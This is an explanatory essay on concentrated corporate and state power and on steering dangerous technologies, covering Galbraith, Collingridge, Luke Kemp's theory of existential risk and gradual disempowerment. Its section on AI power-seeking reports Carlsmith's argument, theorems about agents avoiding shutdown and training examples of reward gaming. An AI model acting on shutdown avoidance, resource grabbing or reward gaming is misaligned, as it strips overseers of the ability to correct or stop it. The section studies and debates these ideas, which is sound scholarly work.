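# Concentrated power in companies and governments and the steering of dangerous technologies

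## What concentrated power is and what it takes to steer a technology

Concentration of power means that a few people or institutions hold a growing share of the ability to decide what happens in a society. It matters most for technologies that can do large-scale harm. Governments and large companies decide how to build and use nuclear weapons and advanced artificial intelligence (AI), while unions, courts, local communities and voters try to check them, with mixed success. Researchers disagree about whether power is becoming more concentrated, whether concentration makes a society less able to correct a dangerous course, and whether the pursuit of power is a root cause of the gravest dangers. Some of this disagreement comes from using the word "power" loosely.

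### Power and its concentration

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the standard definition of power in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. It may rest on money, office, weapons or knowledge, and an actor can hold power without using it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) defines power in terms that suit a company or a state as well as a person, as the ability to secure the outcomes an actor favours, even against the resistance of others.

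Weber distinguished power from authority. A monopolist can dictate terms to trading partners, and a big bank can force other banks into a cartel, but neither has authority until others obey its orders simply because they are orders. Weber thought power shades gradually into authority, as when ordinary debt turns into debt slavery. A company whose software a ministry cannot do without is somewhere between the two, even though it has no right to give the ministry orders.

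People use "concentrated power" to mean four different things: market concentration, inequality of wealth, political concentration and control of a critical technology. These often occur together, but not always.

Market concentration is the share of sales or assets that the largest firms hold. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. On the index that US antitrust agencies use, that market gets the maximum score of 10,000, against about 1,150 for the use of leading AI models (Akimitsu, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Yet ASML cannot choose its own customers, because governments restrict its sales. US pressure has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019 (DutchNews.nl, 2026), and ASML says it has never shipped an EUV machine there (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). In November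 2026 the Dutch trade minister was resisting a US bill that could end ASML's business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). ASML forecasts that this business will be worth about €9 billion in 2026, a fifth of its revenue, according to a Reuters report on Euronext.

Wealth can be very unequal in a country where political power is not concentrated. Sweden, for example, has long combined very unequal private wealth with competitive elections and strong unions. Conversely, the leadership of one party monopolised political decisions in the Soviet Union, which allowed almost no private fortunes. Control of a critical technology does not have to come from wealth or market share either. The president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, but answers to voters, Congress and the courts on most other matters.

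An actor can often use one kind of power to get another. Akimitsu draws on the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a firm both a reason to seek political influence and the money to pay for it, and that the influence then protects the firm's market position. Stead and Hobbs call concentrated power "extreme" only when AI lets a small group acquire great power, use it to disempower most people, and entrench the result so firmly that nobody can contest or undo it. All three steps have to happen, and a large market share is at most part of the first. Some developers have written rules about this possibility. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how far AI models help users who seek to shift power, notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit helping anyone to concentrate power illegitimately.

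### Countervailing power

A counterweight is an organised group or institution that can harm the interests of a powerful actor. The best-known version of the idea is "countervailing power", which the American economist John Kenneth Galbraith described in *American Capitalism* (1952). *The Essential Galbraith* (2001) reprints the central chapter.

Economists since Adam Smith had looked to competition between sellers for restraint, since a seller who overcharges loses business to another. Galbraith argued that once a few large firms dominate an industry and avoid competing on price, restraint comes instead from their workers, suppliers and big customers. These groups have two reasons to organise against a powerful firm. They need protection from it, and they can gain a share of its monopoly profits. In the early 1920s American steelworkers had a seventy-two-hour week, with a twenty-four-hour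 stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. Galbraith attributed the rise of the union that later ended such conditions more to the steel companies' power than to its organisers' talent. Retail chains restrained manufacturers by keeping them unsure of the next order or by setting up their own sources of supply. American unions fitted the theory fairly well. They were strongest in concentrated industries such as cars and steel and almost absent from farming, except in California, where large farms had power over their labourers and organisers kept trying.

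Galbraith knew the mechanism had exceptions. Small house builders never gained any power over the firms that sold them materials. The mechanism also stops working when demand exceeds supply, because a seller with a queue of buyers doesn't have to yield to any one of them. In 2001, Galbraith admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

Galbraith's workers and buyers organise because they deal with the firm and can win some of its profits, but most of the people whom an accident with a dangerous technology might kill are neither staff nor customers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that many potential harms of AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A counterweight is therefore unlikely to grow unaided, and someone has to build it through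 law or politics. Galbraith expected the same of economic life in general. Bunk's *The Forgotten Economic Idea Democrats Need to Rediscover* quotes his 1952 forecast that domestic politics would increasingly centre on whether to support countervailing power.

Ibison's *AI and countervailing power in the UK* lists eight sources of countervailing power in AI. The list followed a November 2024 workshop held by the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity. Courts and voters also belong on the list.

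| Counterweight | Cost it can impose | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Legislatures and regulators | Fines, bans, licence conditions, compulsory disclosure | Pressure for economic growth; reliance on the industry's own information |
| Courts | Damages, orders that halt a project or open its files | Harms that claimants cannot trace to one decision |
| Unions and skilled staff | Strikes, refusal of particular work, resignations | Lack of funds; automation of the work |
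| Rival firms | Loss of customers and employees | A competitor's ownership of the whole supply chain |
| Investors and large customers | Dearer capital, loss of orders | Absence of another supplier |
| Boards and shareholders | Dismissal of executives, changes of policy | Narrow legal duties |
| Journalists and whistleblowers | Exposure, loss of reputation | Non-disclosure agreements |
| Researchers | Independent evidence of harm | Dependence on companies for data and computing power |
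| Campaigns and local communities | Boycotts, protest, delay to building projects | Little money, and competition for it |
| Voters | Loss of office | Long gaps between elections; many issues in one vote |

A strike or a court order can stop work at once, while an exposé or a study hurts mainly when somebody with stronger sanctions acts on it. That dependence makes secrecy a common weakness, and participants in the British workshop named secrecy and lack of money as barriers for every source on the list. Some doubted that government belonged on the list, given how little it disclosed about its own use of algorithms. Its public register held 9 entries at the time of the workshop and still only 23 by the time of Ibison's account of the event. Participants did point to one success, Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023, which groups with little else in common had won by uniting behind the simple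 demand that platforms owe users a duty of care. Nobody at the workshop could name an equivalent demand for AI.

### Steering a technology

To guide a technology well, a society must be able to learn of its dangers, decide what to do about them, enforce the decision, and reverse it if it was wrong. These abilities may be called steering capacity, which is different from the ability to impose burdens on a developer.

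In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the technology policy scholar David Collingridge explained why a society seldom knows a technology's harms while it can still easily change the technology. Croy (1996) reconstructs the argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must still be able to change it. Early on, they can change it but don't know enough to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but other technologies and habits have grown up around it, so changing it means changing many of those too. Collingridge wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012). His example was the car. In 1908 its design was easy to change, but nobody could have predicted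 the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but cities had taken shape around the car.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help much and preferred decisions that are easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly and can undo it cheaply. Croy points out that keeping options open costs money, and someone who truly cannot foresee a technology's effects cannot tell how much to spend on it. But people can usually foresee something. The electric car was new in 1990, for example, yet its consequences were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars. Croy draws the modest conclusion, which seems right, that some of the paths developers pursue should always be easy to abandon. AI policy has its own version of the problem, which Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench useless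 or harmful rules by acting early or leave people exposed by waiting.

Steering a technology is difficult for political reasons as well as reasons of timing. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) draw attention to a political side of Collingridge's work that later writers mostly overlooked. Collingridge argued that learning by trial and error requires different interest groups to share power, each with a veto. If he was right, a society in which one party can ignore the rest will correct its mistakes late or not at all. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how weaker groups would gain that influence.

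A powerful developer could damage each of the four abilities, starting with knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that much of what AI companies know about their training data, safety problems and internal test results never reaches outsiders. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as security. But independent researchers can hardly repeat the work when training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the companies may not have released their best systems. A dominant expert can do similar damage. Genus and Stirling recall Robert Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings became the basis for a mistaken limit on safe exposure.

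Developers can distort government decisions in less visible ways. Major laws take years to pass while AI models improve from month to month, so a developer can gain from delay alone. It can also try for regulatory capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, or supply the assumptions officials rely on. Collingridge described how energy planners built power stations to meet generous forecasts of demand. Consumers then adjusted to the plentiful supply, which made the forecasts come true. A government that relies on AI companies for its view of the future runs the same risk.

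Enforcement weakens when a firm can move to a country with laxer rules, or when a government depends on the firm it is trying to restrain. Stead and Hobbs warn that whoever controls indispensable computing infrastructure or AI models could use that position to resist governance. But concentration can also make enforcement easier. Governments could keep EUV machines out of China largely because one company makes them all, and a hundred suppliers would be much harder to watch.

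The use of AI can be hard to reverse. Services in healthcare, finance and education already rely on a small number of AI models, and Bengio and colleagues note that fixing faults in models after release disrupts these services. Collingridge's signs of an inflexible technology were long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and large AI data centres show all four. Government decisions can also be hard to undo. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher at the Leiden Asia Center, told Reuters that US export controls had created a business case for Chinese chipmaking machines, and lifting the controls would not make those competitors disappear.

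### Existential risk and four views of its source

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This excludes a war that killed hundreds of millions but left the survivors able to rebuild. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if it killed no one, so concentrated power could be an existential catastrophe as well as a cause of one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that anyone who claims concentrated power leads to catastrophe must explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It argues that wide access to powerful AI is not automatically safe either.

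Four views compete:

- The pursuit of power is itself a root of existential risk, as Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of societies, argues, because a few states and companies produce most of the danger as they compete for advantage.
- Institutions serve people largely because they need them as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so AI could strip people of influence without anyone seizing power.
- Some technologies would let so many people do so much damage that only a stronger central authority could contain them.
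- Power remains widely spread among rival firms, states and publics, and fears of its concentration run ahead of the data.

One dispute is about how concentrated AI is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an oligopoly in which five companies control the models that matter, while Akimitsu finds that the use of leading models is spread across a dozen providers. The other disputes are about causes and remedies. One is whether the danger comes from the people who seek power or from the technology, whoever holds it. Another is whether unions, voters and courts would keep their leverage once companies and states no longer needed human labour. A third is whether the rest of society could still correct an authority strong enough to stop a dangerous technology everywhere.

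## The view that the pursuit of power is a root of existential risk

Luke Kemp, who works with Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), argues that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous AI all stem from the way a few people and institutions seek and hold power. Kemp makes the case most fully in *Goliath’s Curse* (2025), a history of why societies collapse. Kemp points out that nuclear weapons were the only well-known global risk in 1950. Diplomacy in the 1980s helped cut the stockpiles by around 80 per cent, but countries have since begun new arms races in algorithms and killer drones. Kemp concludes that removing hazards one at a time will fail in the long run unless people also deal with what keeps producing them.

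### Kemp's argument

Kemp calls a society a "Goliath" if it is built from hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. Rome was a Goliath in which the emperor dominated his subjects, masters dominated slaves, and men dominated women. Kemp divides power into control of decisions, resources, violence and information, and holds that people with a lot of one kind can usually use it to gain the others.

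On this account, humans lived for most of their history in fairly equal nomadic groups that ridiculed, expelled or even killed anyone who tried to dominate. The first states arose where people depended on food that a ruler could easily see, steal and store, where a small group could monopolise the best weapons, and where leaving was hard. Kemp told the podcast The Great Simplification (2025) that New Guinea took up farming about as early as Egypt but never formed a state, because its bananas, yams and taro spoiled too quickly to support a ruling class. Where the conditions held, people could act on their desire for status through dominance and their readiness to obey strong leaders under threat. Holding high rank then made people less empathetic. Kemp locates the "root causes" of global risk in this psychology and the environments that let it shape the world, and so traces the risk further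 back than the pursuit of power itself.

The modern part of the case concerns what Kemp calls "agents of doom", large institutions that contribute to catastrophe and profit from it. Kemp's examples are weapons manufacturers, fossil fuel companies and big technology firms. CSER quotes the thesis of Kemp's essay on them for the BBC, that the source of all these threats is "secretive, unchecked, power". Set out as premises, the argument runs:

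1. A few wealthy and secretive groups produce the gravest hazards.
2. They produce them while competing for profit and power.
3. Concentrated power lets them hide the danger and escape correction.
4. So the pursuit of power lies at the root of existential risk.

Kemp gave figures for the first premise in an interview, Mongabay's *To save humanity and nature we must tackle wealth inequality* (2025). The United States and Russia own 85 per cent of the nuclear stockpile. About ten emitters, counting the European Union as one, produce roughly 80 per cent of emissions. Only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, develop AI at the frontier. Three is on the low side, since *The AI Risk Spectrum* counted five companies that matter. The emissions figure shows that a few governments could solve the problem, but not that a few people caused it, because any such list includes China,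 India and the United States, and its members hold about half the world's people.

Still, the premise is hard to deny for weapons. *Who shapes global risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the writer's neighbours have no influence on whether India and Pakistan fight a nuclear war. It also distinguishes the capacity to destroy the world from the motivation to do so. Kemp's agents accept some chance of a catastrophe, which none of them wants, in order to get something else. The second premise is about what they are trying to get.

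Kemp supports the third premise with cases in which companies hid the dangers of their products. By his account, oil companies did their own climate modelling in the 1980s, understood the danger, buried the results and paid for disinformation. The chemical makers 3M and DuPont knew in the 1970s that some of their PFAS, a group of long-lasting compounds, might cause cancer. PFAS threaten health rather than human survival, but the example is relevant because two competitors kept the same secret. Kemp's interviewer at Mongabay added an example of countries blocking a remedy. Negotiations on a United Nations plastics treaty had just failed because the rules required consensus and a few producing countries objected.

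### Three meanings of "root"

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion depends on what "root" means. It could mean a motive present in every case, a cause without which the risk would not arise, or a factor that could be changed to reduce most of the risk. Kemp's remarks fit each meaning in different places, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

| Hazard | Is the pursuit of power a motive? | Would the risk vanish without it? | Would spreading power reduce it most? |
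|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, mixed with fear | Very largely | Unclear; treaties cut stockpiles while the rivalry went on |
| Fossil fuels | For some producers; users want cheap energy | No | It would weaken vetoes on climate policy |
| Engineered pathogens | In state weapons programmes, rarely in medical research | No | Little help against small groups |
| Advanced AI | Yes, alongside curiosity and hope of benefit | No, though it might grow more slowly | Plausible but untested |
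| Asteroids | No | No | No, except in how people respond |

Nuclear weapons fit the argument best, because it is hard to think of a reason to build thousands of warheads except to deter or defeat a rival. The historian Bess (2022) expects these weapons to threaten humanity for as long as nations compete for power and dominance. Fossil fuels fit it less well, because coal burnt by a society of equals would warm the planet just as much. It is also uncertain whether climate change is an existential risk in the strict sense, which Kemp discusses separately in *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*.

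The pursuit of power explains some of the risk from pathogens, but not all of it. The Soviet Union's vast secret biological weapons programme, which it ran after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, is a clear example of secretive, unchecked power. But the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, whose leader craved power and had little of it, tried to make anthrax and botulinum toxin before it released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. A vaccine laboratory could leak a pathogen without anyone seeking power. If the means to make a pathogen become cheap, reducing the power of the largest institutions won't remove the danger, which is why Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis points towards more central authority.

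AI raises a similar difficulty. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Nielsen argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that artificial superintelligence would confer, and that it would also lower the barriers to other dangerous technologies. Both problems would exist even if the people who built the system had modest ambitions. Kemp makes a narrower claim in El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now*, where he calls AI an "accelerant" of arms races, surveillance and economic extraction, which implies that these were already under way.

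Asteroids are the obvious counterexample. Kemp could fairly answer that the theory concerns dangers people make, but a better answer draws on his view that any risk is the product of a hazard and a society's vulnerability, exposure and response. The pursuit of power doesn't send asteroids towards Earth, but rivalry could spoil the response. The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that a state able to deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also deflect one towards it.

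Kemp's evidence that citizen juries would restrain dangerous technologies rests largely on a thought experiment. Suppose a jury of randomly chosen farmers, cleaners and nurses had had to approve the first atomic test in July 1945. They would have learned that Germany was no longer pursuing a bomb and that the physicist Edward Teller had raised the remote possibility of igniting the atmosphere. Kemp thinks they would obviously have refused. Their refusal is less certain than he suggests, because the project's physicists had by then judged ignition practically impossible and the war with Japan was still going on. In August 1945, a Gallup poll found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of using the bomb on Japanese cities. The respondents had not heard expert evidence or deliberated, as Kemp's jurors would have, so the poll doesn't refute him, but it does show that ordinary people can favour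 a dangerous weapon when they feel threatened.

The remedies also suit some hazards better than others. Kemp proposes a limit of $10 million on personal wealth, a global minimum wage, and citizens' juries whose approval a company would need in addition to its board's. A wealth cap might weaken the oil lobby, but it would not reduce the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. That would require political reforms, and neither government is likely to let a jury decide its nuclear policy while a few people still decide the other's.

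So the first meaning holds for nuclear weapons and much of AI but not for every hazard, the second holds mainly for nuclear weapons, and the third is a promising guess. The cases support, at most, the claim that the pursuit of power is a major cause of human-made dangers.

### What the deaths of old states can show

Kemp also appeals to a much longer record. If concentrated power made societies fragile for five thousand years, it may do so again with worse weapons. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023), which Kemp co-authored, provides the most systematic evidence. It is a statistical study of whether states become more likely to end as they get older.

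Their main source was Kemp's Mortality of States (MOROS) dataset, which supplied 324 premodern states. They checked the result against Seshat, a separate world history databank covering 291 polities. CSER explains that the strictest version of MOROS counts a state as ended when it loses its sovereignty for more than 25 years. The team then applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age.

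The hazard is the chance that a state which has lasted to a given age will end in the next short interval. If age makes no difference, the hazard is a constant *h*, and the share of states surviving after *t* years is *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>. A state that reaches its hundredth year is then as likely to end in that year as a new state is in its first. An earlier study of 42 empires had found this "ageless" pattern, according to the website Resilience. In the larger datasets, the hazard instead rose steeply over the first two centuries and then levelled off, so a few states lasted far longer than the rest. Washington State University reports that this pattern appeared in Europe, the Americas and China. In humans, by contrast, the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years, according to the university's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

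*The vulnerability of aging states* takes this to mean that something inside states wears away their resilience, so that a drought or invasion that a young state would survive destroys an old one. That is a reasonable reading, but the study did not measure the cause, and it describes its result as "inviting a search for mechanisms". Candidates include growing inequality, exhausted soil, accumulated debt and neighbours who learn to copy a state's weapons. A state can also end without collapsing. The builders of MOROS still planned to record whether each state had collapsed, changed form, fallen to conquest or changed dynasty.

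Scheffer told the University of Exeter that modern societies cannot expect to be immune to mechanisms that operated for millennia, and named perceived unfairness as one that could still cause unrest. Kemp adds that modern society intensifies the dense populations, high energy use and hierarchy that collapse has always involved. They may be right about political instability, but the history of the 324 states is almost no evidence about who builds dangerous technology, since none of those states could have ended the human species. Kemp also thinks many collapses did ordinary people good. He reports that infant mortality dropped by 24 per cent in the decade after the Somali state fell in 1991.

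Kemp needs a separate argument to show that fragile states threaten humanity as a whole, and it rests on how connected states have become. He told Mongabay that old states were like separate ladders that each fell alone, while modern states are like a hundred ladders tied together, which are harder to push over but would all fall together. Other states now usually prop up a failed government within about six months, which protects well against small shocks but not at all against one that hits every state. The argument is plausible, but the ageing study doesn't test it.

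Research on disasters is closer to the evidence Kemp needs. He cites the archaeologist Peter Peregrine, who found that more inclusive ancient societies coped better with sudden changes in climate, and a large modern study, which found that democracies recover better from natural disasters. The modern study also found that states with more administrative capacity recover better. To survive a shock, a society apparently needs a government that is both strong and accountable, so this research supports Kemp's case for democracy more clearly than any general case for weaker institutions.

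### Fear, competition and shared blame

States often arm because they are afraid. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to take an interest in atomic research, out of worry that Germany might get a bomb first. International relations theorists call the general problem a security dilemma. One state arms for protection, its neighbour cannot tell this from preparation for attack, and both end up less safe even though neither wanted to dominate.

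Kemp replies that the theory predicts more conflict than actually occurs. On The Great Simplification, he pointed out that players in laboratory versions of these games mostly cooperate once they can talk, and that those who fall into the trap tend to be manipulative, callous or trained in economics. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a cheated player loses a few dollars, while a cheated state may cease to exist. Kemp also argues that fear belongs in his own theory, since threatened people turn to authoritarian leaders, who then threaten their neighbours. That seems right, but if arming from ambition and arming from fear both count as the pursuit of power, no arms race could be evidence against the claim.

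The definition of a Goliath is similarly loose. In a favourable review, Open Forum's *Goliath’s curse*, the palaeontologist John Long observes that even Norway and Australia qualify. A category that includes both Norway and North Korea cannot by itself explain why North Korea built nuclear weapons and Norway did not.

A related objection is that competition can create risk whatever leaders' motives are. Even if every chief executive and defence minister were modest and kind, a company that delayed its product for safety would lose customers to one that didn't, and eventually only the reckless companies would remain. Formal models of technology races work in much this way. Kemp's own history lends the objection support, because he explains the spread of Goliaths partly by selection. Goliaths had larger populations, carried more diseases to which their neighbours had no immunity, and put more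 effort into weapons, so more equal societies either lost to them or copied them.

Kemp answers that supposed rivals cooperate whenever it benefits them. Oil companies compete for customers but lobby together against climate policy. The Israeli firm NSO sold its phone-hacking software, with official approval, to governments that Kemp regards as Israel's adversaries, which makes little sense in a pure arms race. He describes such behaviour as closer to a racket than a race. The examples show that competition doesn't fully explain what these companies do. If companies can agree to suppress evidence, they can presumably agree to slow down, and their failure to do so needs an explanation other than helplessness. But the examples don't show that selection is weak where no racket exists, and replacing bad leaders without changing the rewards would probably disappoint.

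Some of the blame also goes to consumers and voters. Nate Hagens, host of The Great Simplification, suggested to Kemp that oil companies are the pushers but the rest of us are the users. Kemp agreed, then pointed to chemical companies, whose customers could not have known what they were buying. He was firmer when he told Mongabay that the richest 1 per cent of people emit more than the poorest 66 per cent, and that the idea that everyone is to blame was a message the agency Ogilvy & Mather devised for BP in 2004. He adds that majorities in many countries want more action on climate change and bans on nuclear weapons and killer robots, but do not get them.

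Customers are less responsible for what is concealed from them, and voters are less responsible when their votes change nothing. Kemp's statistics on wealth support his argument less well. He attributes between 31 and 64 per cent of the damage across several environmental limits to the top tenth of earners worldwide. That tenth is about 800 million people and includes much of the middle class in rich countries. They consume a great deal, but very few of them have the relevant kind of power.

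The last objection is that concentration alone does not show a path to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* breaks such a path into steps. A hazardous activity must have real effects, the effects must spread, people must fail to stop them, and the survivors must fail to recover. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest, and most of Kemp's evidence concerns the start of the path and the failure to intervene. He offers little evidence beyond the ladders that survivors would fail to recover.

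Kemp argues that an arms race that continues for centuries, with ever better weapons, will sooner or later end in their use. The arithmetic is sound. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1 per cent a year, a number chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one war in a century would be 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 per cent. But the same calculation applies to any persistent risk, whether ambition, fear or accident keeps it going. In Kemp's alternative future, the "Silicon Goliath", the concentration of power is itself the catastrophe, which could happen without a war. A small elite uses data, surveillance and autonomous weapons to make its rule permanent.

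### Existential risk as an excuse for concentrating power

Before he wrote the book, Kemp had worried about a different danger, which was the way researchers study human extinction. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), he and Carla Zoe Cremer argued that the field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They criticised its vague definitions, its poor tools for assessing risk and the little room it made for people with different values. Those values matter because somebody has to decide which futures count as a loss and how much risk is worth running, and a small group of similar people will tend to decide for everyone.

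They also asked the field to account for the dangers of exceptional measures. If humanity's survival is at stake, almost any measure can look acceptable, including secrecy, mass surveillance or emergency rule. Someone who wants such powers for other reasons then has a persuasive argument for them. People can also make this argument sincerely. Kemp said on The Great Simplification that he had once half believed an elected dictator might be the way to tackle climate change. The psychology in his later work suggests why others would agree, since people who feel threatened are more willing to accept a strong leader.

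The magazine New Humanist has raised the same concern about AI, warning that fear of extinction is growing among powerful people and could itself threaten safety and stability. This is a reason to examine emergency powers closely, but it does not show that the danger is unreal, since governments can exploit real threats too.

Kemp's own programme also faces this problem. To impose a worldwide wealth cap, he would start with a group of willing countries, preferably including at least one powerful one, and have them use trade penalties against tax havens that refused. That may be justified, but states would still be using concentrated power over weaker ones in the name of averting a danger to everybody, which is exactly the kind of measure that *Democratising Risk* asks people to scrutinise.

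### Would AI systems seek power?

A separate body of work applies the idea of power-seeking to AI systems themselves. Its best-known version is Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. The argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals, at a price they can afford.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
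3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to use.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith made each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each of the six premises 80 per cent would get 0.8<sup>6</sup>, about 26 per cent. Carlsmith's own estimate was roughly 5 per cent in 2021 and above 10 per cent a year later.

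The third and fourth premises rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals may all want money, computing power and continued operation, because these help with nearly any goal. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that this conflates several claims of different strength. The weakest is that power would help an agent reach its goal. A stronger claim is that many agents will in fact pursue power, and a far stronger one is that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument therefore applies only to agents without comparable scruples.

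Defenders point to cases in which training produced the wrong goal. An agent rewarded for minimising the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. When he told GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer fast, it refused to give everyone tumours for research. But a chatbot's response to an outrageous proposal is weak evidence of what an agent will do in the middle of a long task, when the shortcut is less shocking and nobody has asked about it.

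Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove the point mathematically. They modelled an agent that moves between states of the world and collects rewards, and counted how many possible reward functions favour keeping options open. In a simplified case, shutdown leads to one final state, while staying on lets the agent choose among three. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to these four states, three-quarters put the highest reward among the three, and in those cases an agent that maximises reward will avoid shutdown.

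An earlier model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions. An agent moves resources between them to maximise the sum of the values it places on each region. It will strip the resources from any region whose state it doesn't care about, and even from one it values if using them elsewhere would increase that sum.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds five gaps between such results and the conclusion people draw from them:

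- The theorems prove something weaker than catastrophe, such as a tendency to avoid shutdown.
- They assume an agent wise enough to defeat humanity but simple enough for basic reinforcement learning (training by reward) to describe.
- They say almost nothing about designers, who do not pick reward functions at random.
- Some of the threats they describe have easy technical fixes.
- They leave out moral understanding, which existing models already show to some degree.

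The point about designers seems the most damaging. Counting reward functions shows what would happen if designers used no judgement, but the disagreement is about how well their judgement will work. Still, Thorstad's critique shows only that the arguments are incomplete, and their conclusion may still be true. Even an agent that only avoids shutdown has disabled one of the main safeguards against its other mistakes.

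Power can also be useful but not worth fighting for. A reader commenting on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* notes that the standard models of conflict between firms or countries rarely predict war as the normal state of affairs, even when the parties have different aims and unequal strength. The reader sees no reason why AI should be an exception.

Much of this carries over to institutions. Money, information and freedom from interference help a company or a ministry with almost anything it does, and no theorem is needed to show that institutions seek them. Thorstad's bank example carries over less well, because it depends on one mind weighing its goals against its scruples. A corporation divides that judgement among thousands of people, each of whom may see only a harmless part. Kemp asks his listeners to picture ExxonMobil or the United States as a person who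 boasts constantly, gives away less than 1 per cent of their wealth, and stockpiles weapons out of suspicion of the neighbours. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because institutions, unlike AI systems, consist of people who can refuse, resign or leak.

Institutions also depend on soldiers, staff and taxpayers, at least until AI can replace them. An institution's leaders would die in a nuclear war or pandemic along with everyone else, whereas an AI system might not need a living population. Nobody yet knows how to rewrite a trained system's goals as confidently as a legislature can rewrite a company's legal duties.

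Carlsmith's and Kemp's arguments differ most in how the harm comes about. In Carlsmith's argument, an AI causes catastrophe by seeking control and getting it, so Thorstad is right to demand evidence of an extreme appetite for power. Most of Kemp's cases involve rival states or companies that cause a catastrophe by accident, which requires only an ordinary appetite for advantage and a willingness to run small risks repeatedly. Thorstad's objection about the degree of power-seeking therefore does little to weaken Kemp's argument, except in the case of the Silicon Goliath, which requires someone who wants lasting control.

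Both arguments bear on Carlsmith's second premise, which concerns the incentive to build powerful agents. Thorstad cites Cremer and Kemp for the possible reply that nobody able to build such systems will have a strong incentive to do so. That reply is hard to reconcile with Kemp's later account of companies producing grave risks for private profit and power, which fits the behaviour of AI developers better. If Kemp's later account is right, human power-seeking could bring about an AI catastrophe even if the AI systems had no desire for power, because it would determine how soon people build them and how much risk they accept in doing so.

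## The view that institutions serve people only while they need them

People could also lose control of their future without any person or machine seeking power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests mainly because they depend on people for work, taxes, military service and consent. If AI comes to supply these things more cheaply, the reasons for treating people well will weaken, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. They call the resulting loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state "gradual disempowerment".

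### How influence could slip away

People influence institutions partly by deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, and partly because institutions need them to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence probably matters more, and that people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. They do not claim that institutions are just. Governments have seized property and organised genocide, but even those governments needed people to carry out their orders, and regimes that could not meet basic needs eventually collapsed.

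Most people are both workers and customers. Household spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of output for over a century. Businesses make what people want because people have wages to spend. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, for example, but a person has to know which sum is worth doing. An AI system that could do both would leave displaced workers with few better jobs to move to.

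Companies would adopt such systems because their rivals did. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for software. Workers would stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would speed up the change. People might stay comfortable throughout, living on investments or state payments, while AI systems made more and more of the economy's decisions. In a worse version, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some necessities would become unaffordable while entertainment cost almost nothing. Wages may be a poor early warning, since in a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, they rise at first and then collapse before AI takes over the last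 tasks.

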